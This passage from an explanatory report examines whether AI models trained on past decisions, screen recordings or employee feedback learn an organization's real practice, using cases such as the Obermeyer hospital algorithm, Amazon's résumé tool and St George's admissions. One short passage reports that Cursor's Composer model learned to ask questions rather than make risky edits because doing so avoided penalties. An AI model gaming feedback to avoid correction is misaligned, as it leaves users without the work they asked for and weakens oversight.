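- **Accuracy of the model:** G × R_e

R_e is how well a weighted sum of the scores can predict the diagnosis, and R_s is how well another weighted sum can predict the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions. C is the accuracy of the part of the judge's ratings that a weighted sum doesn't capture. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. On this task, inconsistency lowers the psychologist's accuracy by 0.07, to 0.24 (0.31 × R_s), and subtler judgments add back only about 0.05.

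Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked slightly better than the typical equation, with a correlation of 0.35. Fitting an equation to that average brought no further gain, presumably because averaging had already canceled out most of the inconsistency.

The expense model also removes inconsistency when it turns the approvers' 90 payments into 100, or their 40 into none. Whether that is an improvement depends on the standard used. Goldberg could check judgments against diagnoses, but if the standard is the written rule, going from 90 payments to 100 makes the results worse. Goldberg also quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception, a model of their judgments will reproduce it. Individual approvers' quirks may cancel out in a large file, but a habit shared by the whole team will remain.

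In 1971 the psychologist Robyn Dawes stated that models can outperform judges in this way only if the judges' departures from sound principles are not systematically related to the recorded facts. The seniority example fails this condition because the approvers' leniency depends on a fact in the file, so the model learns the leniency too.

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, then cast doubt on this explanation. For each of five sets of predictions, Dawes tested 10,000 equations with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each fact counted. In three of the five sets, the random equations on average predicted better than equations fitted to the judges' predictions. When students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. The correlation was 0.50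 for equations fitted to their predictions, 0.51 for random weights and 0.60 for equal weights.

Dawes suggested that weighted sums may do well at these tasks as long as each weight has the right sign, whoever chooses the weights. If so, a model trained on experts' decisions could predict outcomes well without having learned much about how those experts decide. To find out whether its model has learned actual practice, a company has to compare the model's outputs with the experts' decisions, particularly the unusual ones.

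### Outcomes the company never sees

To avoid copying its approvers, a company might train a model to predict outcomes, such as whether a later audit will find a claim to be genuine. But its past decisions still determine which outcomes it can observe.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, explain the problem with loans. If a bank turns an applicant down, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. They credit the name for this problem, selective labels, to Lakkaraju and colleagues. In slightly simplified notation, a case with facts x and outcome y appears in the bank's data with a probability proportional to

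P(y | x) × π(accept | x) × P(x),

where π(accept | x) is the chance that the bank's past practice was to accept such an applicant. If that chance is zero, these applicants disappear from the outcome data, however many of them applied.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a model that performs as well as possible on the accepted cases may keep rejecting people the bank should have accepted. Collecting more data under the same fixed cutoff doesn't solve this. They propose decision rules with some randomness, so that the bank occasionally accepts applicants of every kind and can learn from the results.

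In the expense example, suppose auditors check only paid claims, and approvers have never paid a junior employee's claim without a receipt. The company then has evidence about how honest its senior staff are, but none about its junior staff. If approvers had instead followed the policy perfectly and rejected all 100 small claims, the company could not learn from its audits whether such claims are usually genuine. To find out, it would have to pay some of them against its own policy.

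### Medical spending as a measure of need

Even when a company can observe an outcome for everyone, the outcome may not measure what the company cares about. For example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for a program of extra care. The stated aim was to find people with complex health needs, but the algorithm used a year of insurance records to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. Its inputs did not include race.

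The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

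As a forecast of spending, the algorithm had no such problem. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to possible causes such as transport, competing demands from work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors perceive and treat Black patients. A model that predicted spending accurately had to reproduce this gap, even though nobody had set a policy of spending less on Black patients.

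Cost was an understandable choice because saving money was part of the program's purpose and other developers used the same label. To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The patients in its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

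Doctors helped decide who joined the program, but they corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the same enrollment rates, would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that data had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the patients, inputs and training process the same, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

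## Did Amazon's résumé-screening model learn the company's hiring practice?

It is unclear from the original news report whether anyone trained Amazon's abandoned résumé-screening model on past decisions. The model is one of the best-known examples of an AI system that was biased against women, and the usual account is that it learned to favor men because the company's recruiters had done so for years. If that account is right, the model would be a clear case of AI learning a company's actual practice from its past decisions.

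### What Reuters reported

Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. The work began in 2014, and a team in Amazon's Edinburgh engineering office grew to around a dozen people. They wanted software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. One source said the hope was to put in 100 résumés, get back the top five candidates and hire them.

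The team created 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained each one to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models looked for patterns in ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realized that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system penalized résumés that included the word "women's", as in captain of a women's chess club, and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as writing code, and favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

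Amazon edited the programs to treat the penalized terms neutrally. Dastin's sources said the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways, and the example of the verbs suggests how. By early 2017 executives had lost hope for the project, and Amazon disbanded the team.

Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on the rankings alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters looked at the recommendations. Both accounts could be true if looking at a ranking doesn't count as evaluating a candidate, but the company did not elaborate.

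### The missing label

Dastin's report does not name a training label. Amazon's models might have predicted whether the company interviewed an applicant, whether it hired them, or how managers later rated their work. Or they might have had no label and scored each new résumé by how closely it resembled the old ones. The choice could matter a great deal, as it did for the hospital algorithm.

Later writers have filled this gap in different ways. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* presents the case as an example of AI entrenching existing human biases. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* attributes the bias to training mainly on male employees' résumés. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, argues that software that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually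 certain to reproduce the existing workforce. But Dastin describes submitted résumés, which would include those of applicants Amazon rejected.

Suppose 800 men and 200 women with similar qualifications applied for engineering jobs, and recruiters hired 10% of each group, or 80 men and 20 women. A model trained to predict who was hired would estimate a 10% chance for both sexes. The hiring rates would give it no basis for penalizing the word "women's", even though four in five applicants were men. If recruiters had hired only 10 of the women, the model would copy that practice. Its estimate for women would fall to 5%, and a word that identified an applicant as a woman would lower her score.

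Now suppose the model scores résumés by their resemblance to the 1,000 old ones. Terms that are common on men's résumés will tend to raise the score, and "women's" will tend to lower it, regardless of whom the recruiters hired. Training only on the 100 successful applicants would have a similar effect, because 80 of them are men. Either way, the model would penalize women even though the recruiters had hired both sexes at the same rate.

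Chance could also produce a penalty. Suppose recruiters hired one applicant in ten regardless of college, and only ten graduates of a particular women's college had applied for the jobs one model covered. The probability that recruiters hired none of the ten is 35%, and the model might then learn to penalize the college. Dividing the applications among 500 models makes such small samples more likely, and 50,000 terms give each model many opportunities to learn a false pattern.

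These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What the old applications would show | How the models would behave |
|---|---|---|
| They copied past selections | Recruiters chose women less often than similarly qualified men | Scores would predict recruiters' decisions on applications left out of training |
| They learned who had applied | Most applicants were men, but recruiters may have chosen both sexes at equal rates | The penalty would be larger for jobs with a higher share of male applicants |
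| They were poor models | The penalized terms had no stable link to past selections | Penalties would change with a new sample of résumés, and would also fall on mixed colleges with few applicants |

Dastin's report offers the least support for the idea that the models copied Amazon's hiring practice. His sources said that the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and that the results were almost random when Amazon shut the project down. Amazon's recruiters presumably did not hire at random, so models that had learned their practice should have done better. Dastin emphasizes that most of the résumés came from men, which fits the idea that the models learned who had applied.

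Chance alone is a less convincing explanation of the bias, because the model's treatment of "women's", the two colleges and the verbs consistently disadvantaged women. But people checking for gender bias would notice those terms and might overlook equally arbitrary penalties on neutral ones. The explanations are also compatible, since a model can be nearly useless at picking engineers and still score women lower.

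To decide between them, an investigator would need each old application's training label and outcome, and the applicant's sex and qualifications. The models' scores on applications left out of training would show whether they had learned to choose as recruiters did. The best decisions to use would be those made before recruiters started looking at the recommendations, which could have influenced later decisions. Dastin's report contains none of these records, and Amazon did not disclose even the gender breakdown of its technical workforce. Without these records, the case is reasonable evidence that a model trained on a company's files can disadvantage women, but weak evidence that this one learned how Amazon's recruiters made decisions.

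### St George's Hospital Medical School

A much better-documented example comes from London, where Geoffrey Franglen set out to write an admissions program that copied the work of human assessors. Franglen was vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School and one of its admissions assessors. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected about three quarters of applicants on their written applications alone. About 70% of those interviewed received an offer, so the first screening mattered a lot.

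Franglen studied how the assessors made their choices and wrote a program to mimic them. He hoped it would save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. He devised the rules himself and adjusted them until the results matched the assessors', which was closer to policy capturing than to machine learning in the modern sense. In 1979 the program and the assessors graded the same applicants, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

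In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination in Britain. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The commission found that an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and that women lost three points on average. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

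In February 1988 the commission concluded that St George's had broken the Race Relations Act. The school appeared to have adequate equal-opportunities policies, so the program followed its actual practice instead of those policies. Assessors could have discriminated for years without leaving much proof, but the deductions were written into the program. IEEE Spectrum suggests that the written record is why St George's was caught at a time when discrimination was common at British universities.

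Lowry and Macpherson write that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system, and they cite its 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's grades. IEEE Spectrum describes that figure as the share of cases in which the program and the panel agreed, not a correlation. If it refers to agreement about whom to interview, a program that rejected everyone would have agreed with the panel about 75% of the time. Even 95% agreement would leave 100 disagreements among 2,000 applicants, more than the 60 who may have lost interviews through discrimination. The program could therefore have matched the panel closely overall while treating women or minority applicants worse than the panel did.

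The way Franglen built the program is stronger evidence. When colleagues on an internal review questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, he said the rules came from data on earlier admissions. He also said the rules would have only a marginal effect, which is hard to reconcile with a 15-point deduction. The applications that both the program and the panel graded in 1979 would allow a direct test. If the program only copied the panel, both should have marked down women and applicants with non-European names by about the same amount.

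St George's also shows that the mix of people an institution admits is not enough to judge how it chooses them. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so it looked better than some of its peers. Lowry and Macpherson point out that such percentages mean little without knowing how many people from each group applied. The same is true of the mostly male résumés at Amazon.

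### Lawsuits over learning from employers' choices

Two lawsuits in the United States allege that hiring software has learned from employers' past choices, but neither has yet proved this. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected each time. The plaintiffs claim that the tools rely on biased training data or copy and worsen earlier discriminatory hiring, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The complaint also alleges that one product, Workday Assessment Connector, uses machine learning to adjust its recommendations to an employer's behavior. Workday replied that this product only connects employers to other companies' AI features, according to HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination*.

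In July 2024 the judge allowed Mobley to argue disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group disproportionately, whatever its intent. Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024) quotes the court as finding it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. The court based this on the number and timing of the rejections and the alleged bias in the training data. On a motion to dismiss, a court decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true.

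In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants over 40 join the age claim against Workday as a group. Workday had argued that its tools' effects could vary between employers, for example if a tool trained itself on each employer's workforce, but the court rejected this objection, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Even a tool trained on an employer's workforce would not necessarily learn how the employer chooses, because a list of current employees leaves out the applicants the employer rejected.

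Workday says that its AI compares the qualifications in an application with those the employer has identified as necessary, and that nobody trained it to use or identify race, age or disability. If so, the software applies employers' stated requirements, but the plaintiffs allege that it also reflects employers' past practice.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to deny the plaintiffs' request for wider classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed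 feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison doesn't show whether rejection was equally common at both kinds of employer. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

The other case, *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, is against an employer instead of a software vendor. Arshon Harper, who is Black, says that Sirius XM rejected him for about 150 jobs. According to Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026), his central allegation is that the company's screening tool, iCIMS, bases its scores on historical hiring data and so carries over past human bias. He also alleges that it uses schools, zip codes and work histories that can stand in for race. In January 2026 Sirius XM asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling before trial based on the two sides' written claims, and filed its reply brief in March, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. As of mid-August, the court had made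 no factual findings.

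## What does a model learn from recorded work?

A file of past decisions shows what approvers decided, but not how. A recording of their screens also shows the steps they took, including some that no manual mentions. Whether a model can learn actual practice from the recording depends on how well the model generalizes from those steps and whether people work as usual when they know they are being recorded.

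### From screens and clicks to training examples

To imitate recorded work, a model needs pairs of situations and actions. Suppose an approver's screen shows a $60 claim without a receipt, and she clicks on the claimant's history. That is one pair. The next screen lists the claimant's past claims, and she goes back. On the third screen, she clicks "approve". If s₁ is the first situation (including anything relevant that came before it) and a₁ is what she did there, the usual loss for a recording of n steps is

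−log p(a₁ | s₁) − log p(a₂ | s₂) − … − log p(aₙ | sₙ).

Training on recorded work uses the same method as training on past decisions, except that every step has a label. A company can also put the recording in the model's input as a demonstration, without changing the weights.

The recording captures the order of the steps and the habit of checking the history before paying a small claim, which the expense policy doesn't require. It might also capture a keyboard shortcut, or a workaround such as entering one large claim as two small ones because the software rejects the total. Argyris and Schön thought that people often can't describe what they know how to do, and a recording doesn't depend on their description.

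But the recording leaves out the reasons. The approver may have opened the history to look for repeated missing receipts, or to check the claimant's seniority. She may also have considered asking for a receipt and decided against it, which the screen would not show. The formula has terms only for the actions she took, so the model has to infer her rule from them.

### Learning a rule from a video

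*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents can make that inference. It used 110 computer tasks and 50 simulated-robot tasks, each with three versions of an often arbitrary rule. In a Minesweeper task, for example, the agent has to open one safe cell on each board. One version of the rule calls for the safe cell nearest the upper-left corner, and another for the one with the most unopened neighbors. The model's input includes either the rule as text or a video of a person applying it without stating it. When given neither, the models succeeded on at most 8% of the computer tasks.

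The two strongest models learned about equally well from text and video. On the computer tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 82% of the time with either, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded 76% of the time with text and 77% with video. The other four models did better with text, by 6.1 percentage points on average.

Video worked about as well as text when the finished work made the rule visible, as with a format or an arrangement of objects, but less well when the criteria were hidden. Text led by 9.6 points for rules about which procedure to follow, 7.9 for rules about how to label items and 4.5 for rules about which items to select. These figures combine all six models, so the weaker ones may account for much of the difference.

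A video of someone paying a $60 expense claim shows the payment but not the $75 limit that approvers apply.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether agents had learned the rule or were just repeating what they saw. On 13 computer tasks, they compared success in the exact situation from the video with success in a new instance of the same task. The success rate fell by 29.5 percentage points in the new instance when agents were given video, but barely changed when they were given text. Almost all of the fall came from the four weaker models, whose success rate dropped from 84.6% to 46.2%. A company that tested such a model on the cases in its recordings could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had learned the rule.

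An agent can identify the right rule and still fail the task, though. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra picked the right rule from a list for 97% of the computer tasks before it acted, but it completed only 58% of them.

### Incidental details

A recording also contains details that have nothing to do with the rule. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) gives the example of making a slide's title bold and setting it in 36-point type. The raw log has seven steps: click on the title, press Ctrl+A, press Ctrl+B, click on the font size, press Ctrl+A, type "36" and press Enter. Nothing in the log marks the "36" as specific to this task or the keystrokes as something that would be useful in others.

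Xing and colleagues gave demonstrations of 85 Google Slides tasks to Claude Sonnet 4. For 43 of the tasks, the written request was vague, such as making a slide look more professional. The model passed 33 of these without a demonstration, 37 with a flat list of steps, and 39 when the same steps were grouped under headings such as "Apply bold formatting". Xing and colleagues claim in their subtitle that structure beats flat logs, but a difference of two tasks is weak evidence for that. There is better evidence that demonstrations help at all with vague requests. One demonstration, for instance, included the shortcut for creating a new slide, which the model did not use on its own.

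Demonstrations did not help overall on the other 42 tasks, where the request was precise. On two of these tasks, the model succeeded in all three attempts without a demonstration and failed every time with one, whatever the format. The demonstrations for those two included coordinates or colors that did not match the task.

An expense recording contains many similar details, such as the cost code an approver typed or the order in which she happened to open her windows. Recording many people doing the same job should help the model ignore these details. As with past decisions, though, it probably won't help the model ignore an unnecessary step that the whole team takes.

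### A customer-support assistant trained on successful chats

The best evidence that a model can learn useful practice from a real workplace comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The employer, a Fortune 500 company, sells business software to small American firms. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by text chat. Their sessions averaged 40 minutes, and they spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

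An outside vendor had fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on records of the company's chats. Each record included outcomes, such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took, and the training gave more weight to chats by top performers. During a live chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Workers could ignore the suggestions, and followed 38% of them on average.

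The training gave more weight to the best workers' chats, so the model learned what they do more than what workers usually do. The vendor also trained the model to prefer replies that expressed empathy, provided suitable documentation and avoided unprofessional language, so it learned from chosen standards as well as from practice.

Workers got access to the assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, partly because only two people were available to train them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare how a worker's results changed after getting the assistant with how results changed over the same months among workers who didn't have it. They found that access raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15%.

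The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant. The most skilled fifth did not solve significantly more or fewer, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Workers with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

This is what one would expect if the assistant was passing on the best workers' methods, since those workers had little to learn from them. Two other findings fit this explanation. After the assistant arrived, the messages of low- and high-skilled workers became more alike, with their similarity score rising from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this finding only suggestive, because the topics of the chats may have changed. And when technical faults cut off the suggestions, workers who had been following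 them closely still finished chats faster than they had before they got the assistant, though the estimates for these outages are noisy.

The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the recorded chats. It had no comparison group using an assistant that wasn't trained on them, and a general-purpose model with links to the right documents might also have helped beginners most. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomized trial at the Chinese company Alibaba in which service quality also improved more among weaker support workers. Any assistant that is better than the weakest workers but no better than the strongest could produce this pattern, wherever it got its knowledge.

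The results also don't show whether the top performers were following the company's procedures or had found something better. Someone would have to compare the steps in their chats with the prescribed process to find out.

Once people start using a model like this, it also affects the next set of recordings. The company's best workers followed more of the suggestions over time, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their chats. The vendor kept using those chats for training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the assistant got worse during their study, but over a longer period, a model trained this way could learn more from its own earlier suggestions and less from people.

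### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

The support company already had records of its chats, while Meta, the owner of Facebook, set out to create recordings for training. In April 2026 it began installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta called the program the Model Capability Initiative.

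Meta said that its models needed real examples of how people use computers, such as navigating dropdown menus. eWeek's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements for AI Training* (2026) quotes an internal memo telling employees they could help "simply by doing their daily work". The company therefore wanted records of ordinary work, but mostly to capture basic computer skills. Knowing how people click through a menu is useful to an agent in any office, but it has little to do with how one company's approvers treat a missing receipt.

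The software could observe activity in Gmail, so employees asked how Meta would avoid collecting users' personal information or employees' own health and financial details. When one asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that this was not possible on a work laptop. Meta said that it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data in performance reviews. Platformer reports that privacy and labor laws kept the program out of Europe.

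By early June, more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against Meta's program to record employees' keystrokes and mouse movements. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). On June 22 it suspended the whole program because sensitive data had been open to everyone at the company. This reportedly included private conversations and performance data (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

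Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the program was still suspended in mid-September. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) reports that by then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures and Meta was saying any return would be optional.

The Next Web writes that the software fed the recordings into Meta's models as training data. Token Runner found that published accounts conflict on whether the recordings ever trained a model, and it makes no claim either way. Neither describes any test of what a model learned, so the program is evidence that a large company valued such recordings, but not that they worked.

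The concessions could also have changed what the recordings contained. An employee who can pause the software for half an hour may do so before checking a bank balance or before taking a shortcut that a manager might not like. If many employees pause it before taking shortcuts, the recordings will make the company's work look more orderly than it is.

### How people act when someone is watching

People who know that a learner is watching may change what they do even if they have nothing to hide. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, explain this with a model of teaching. If a teacher wants to convey an idea h, the probability of choosing example d is

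P(d | h) = P(h | d)^α / Σ P(h | d′)^α,

where P(h | d) is how strongly the learner would believe h after seeing d. The sum covers all the available examples, and α sets how strongly the teacher favors the most informative ones. To teach "even numbers", for instance, 2, 18 and 202 are better examples than 2, 2 and 2, although both sets are correct.

Suppose an approver opens receipts only for claims above $50, and a trainee wonders whether she opens all of them. Watching her open the receipt for a $60 claim leaves his belief in the right rule at 50%, because she would do that under either rule. Watching her approve a $40 claim without opening the receipt might raise it to 90%. With α = 1, she would show him the $40 claim 64% of the time, or 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5). That could be far more often than such claims come up in her ordinary work.

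Ho and colleagues tested the idea with simple grid games. In one, 59 people moved to one of three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner which goal was the right one. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took a route that made their destination clearer. People showing a partner took such a route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal.

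In a second game, with 58 people, some colored squares were safe and others lost players points. People who were teaching took detours across safe colors and went back over the same squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for people who weren't teaching. A standard algorithm that infers a person's goals from their actions learned the value of the colors more accurately from the teachers than from the other players.

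Deliberate demonstrations may therefore be better for teaching a rule but worse as a record of normal work. A model that copied the teachers' moves exactly would also copy their detours. People made the videos in *ICLWorld* to demonstrate a rule, so the results may not apply to recordings of ordinary work.

Employees may also have something to hide. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a phone factory in southern China where managers could see every production line. Three students took jobs on the lines, and only three senior managers knew who they were. Their coworkers taught them a "ton of little tricks" for working faster, but told them to follow the process on the official chart whenever a manager or customer came near.

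One job was to attach bar-code stickers to circuit-board covers. Workers were officially supposed to attach each sticker and then scan it. They scanned the stickers on the roll instead, and one student reported that this let them apply the stickers at least four times as fast. The written records were unreliable too. A student noticed that the person who filled in the hourly production board always wrote 240 units, although output seemed to vary from hour to hour.

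Bernstein then hung curtains around two randomly chosen lines out of about 16. Over the next five months, their average output was 240 working devices an hour, up from 216. Average output on the other lines went from 219 to 218. Workers credited the improvement partly to being able to adjust the line and try out ideas in private, and partly to fewer interruptions, so the gain doesn't measure the value of the hidden methods alone. The gain also comes from only two lines, although each had a day shift and a night shift.

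If managers had stood beside those lines and filmed them to train a robot, the robot would probably have learned the official process. Recorded work is usually classed as a signal of actual practice, but these recordings would have shown stated policy and a slower way of working.

Software on a laptop is less conspicuous than a manager on a factory floor. Few people could keep up a performance all day for months, and people don't always try to. The recordings at SF Express captured auditors' conventions that no document described, perhaps because the auditors saw no reason to hide them. Recordings are most likely to miss the practices that employees expect to get them into trouble. For example, an approver who knows that the company is recording her screen may well start asking for the receipt.

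## What does a model learn from employees' labels and feedback?

Feedback mostly teaches a model what employees approve of when asked, which may differ from both the written policy and their usual practice. An approver might pay $60 claims without receipts every week, tell the compliance team that such claims break the rules, and still rate a model poorly for rejecting one. She could be sincere each time, and a model would learn something different from each.

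### Labels, ratings and corrections

When a company asks for labels, it chooses the cases, the employees and the question. The wording of the question matters because the same person can answer "Would you pay this claim?" and "Does this claim break the policy?" differently. The employees usually judge each case from scratch, and nobody gains or loses money by their answers. Because labeling is assigned, the company gets an answer for every case, though only from the people it picked. It then trains the model on these labels as it would on past decisions.

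Ratings and choices are judgments of answers the model has already written. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) describes how each can train a reward model, which scores answers. If an employee rates an answer v, training reduces (v − r)², where r is the reward model's score for that answer. Choices train the reward model through the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two scores. An employee who picks the less bad of two wrong answers therefore produces the same data as one who picks the better of two good ones.

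Few people volunteer ratings. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal assistant at the chipmaker NVIDIA that serves more than 30,000 employees and receives about 2,000 queries a week. In three months it collected 495 thumbs-down ratings, or roughly one for every 50 queries. Employees were more likely to report bad answers than good ones, rarely explained their ratings, and sometimes blamed the wrong cause when they did. In 26 of the 495 cases, the software had sent the query to the wrong component. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. A thumbs-down on that answer is not evidence about NVIDIA's vacation policy or how managers apply it.

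Employees also give feedback when they edit a model's draft or override its decision during their work. They are judging whether the output is good enough to use in a real case. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to learn from an edit. The model can imitate the edited text or learn to prefer it to its draft.

Feedback comes from employees already handling the case, but they may let a decision stand even if they disagree with it. Suppose a model follows the policy and rejects all 100 small claims without receipts. Approvers would have paid 90 of them, but they override only 40 of the rejections because each override requires filling in a form. If the company counts the other 60 as agreement, the data will have a 40% approval rate, and a model trained on it to output the likelier decision will keep rejecting every claim.

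A model can also learn to avoid being corrected. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrained its Composer model on users' reactions. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because asking carried no penalty. An expense model that learned to minimize overrides might similarly refer every difficult claim to a human.

### Judging facts and judging violations

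An experiment by Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, shows how much labels can depend on the question. The researchers invented four codes, each banning three features:

- **Dress code:** high skin exposure, text or images on clothing, and short shorts or skirts
- **School meals:** high sugar content, a lot of fried food, and less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables
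- **Dogs in apartments:** large size, poor grooming and an aggressive appearance
- **Forum comments:** negative remarks about personal characteristics such as race or religion, threats, and obscene language

An item broke the code if it had any of the three features. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments and got 20 labels per item in each condition. They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

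One group marked whether each feature was present without seeing the rule, and the researchers then applied the rule mechanically. The other group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their decision.

The group judging violations was more lenient under all four codes, although the two methods should logically give the same result. On average, the share of people who found a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points lower in that group for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points lower for clothes and comments. The group was stricter on some items. Ignoring direction, the average gap was about 20 points for meals and dogs and 10 for clothes and comments.

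The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. It reached 63% among meals whose features people often disagreed about. The researchers chose items that arguably had at least one banned feature, so a file of clear cases would probably show smaller differences.

The lenient group had the rule in front of them, so ignorance of it can't explain their leniency. For 11 of the 12 features, they were also less likely than the other group to mark the feature as present, so they weren't simply excusing violations. In effect, a dog had to be bigger before they would call it large. Telling the fact-marking group about the setting, such as an office or school, didn't remove the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt because wrongly finding a violation could harm someone, but did not test this.

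The researchers then trained image and text models on both sets of labels and compared their outputs with people's direct judgments of violations. Models trained on the fact-based labels were less accurate and more likely to report violations that people had not found. The loss of accuracy was comparable to the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. These models are small and old by current standards, but the gap was in the labels people gave, so a more capable model might learn it more precisely.

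A similar gap could change a company's decisions. Suppose a policy bans "lavish" meals, and 60% of employees call a certain dinner lavish but only 45% say it breaks the policy. A model that outputs the more likely answer would reject the expense claim if it learned from the first set of answers and approve it if it learned from the second.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what a firm's staff would do. The online workers were applying invented rules and had no colleagues to protect, no established habits and no manager who might read their labels, so their leniency didn't reflect any organization's practice. The banned features were also mostly matters of degree. Checking whether a claim exceeds $50 and has a receipt takes little judgment, so a gap this large seems unlikely for that rule.

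### What choices between answers reward

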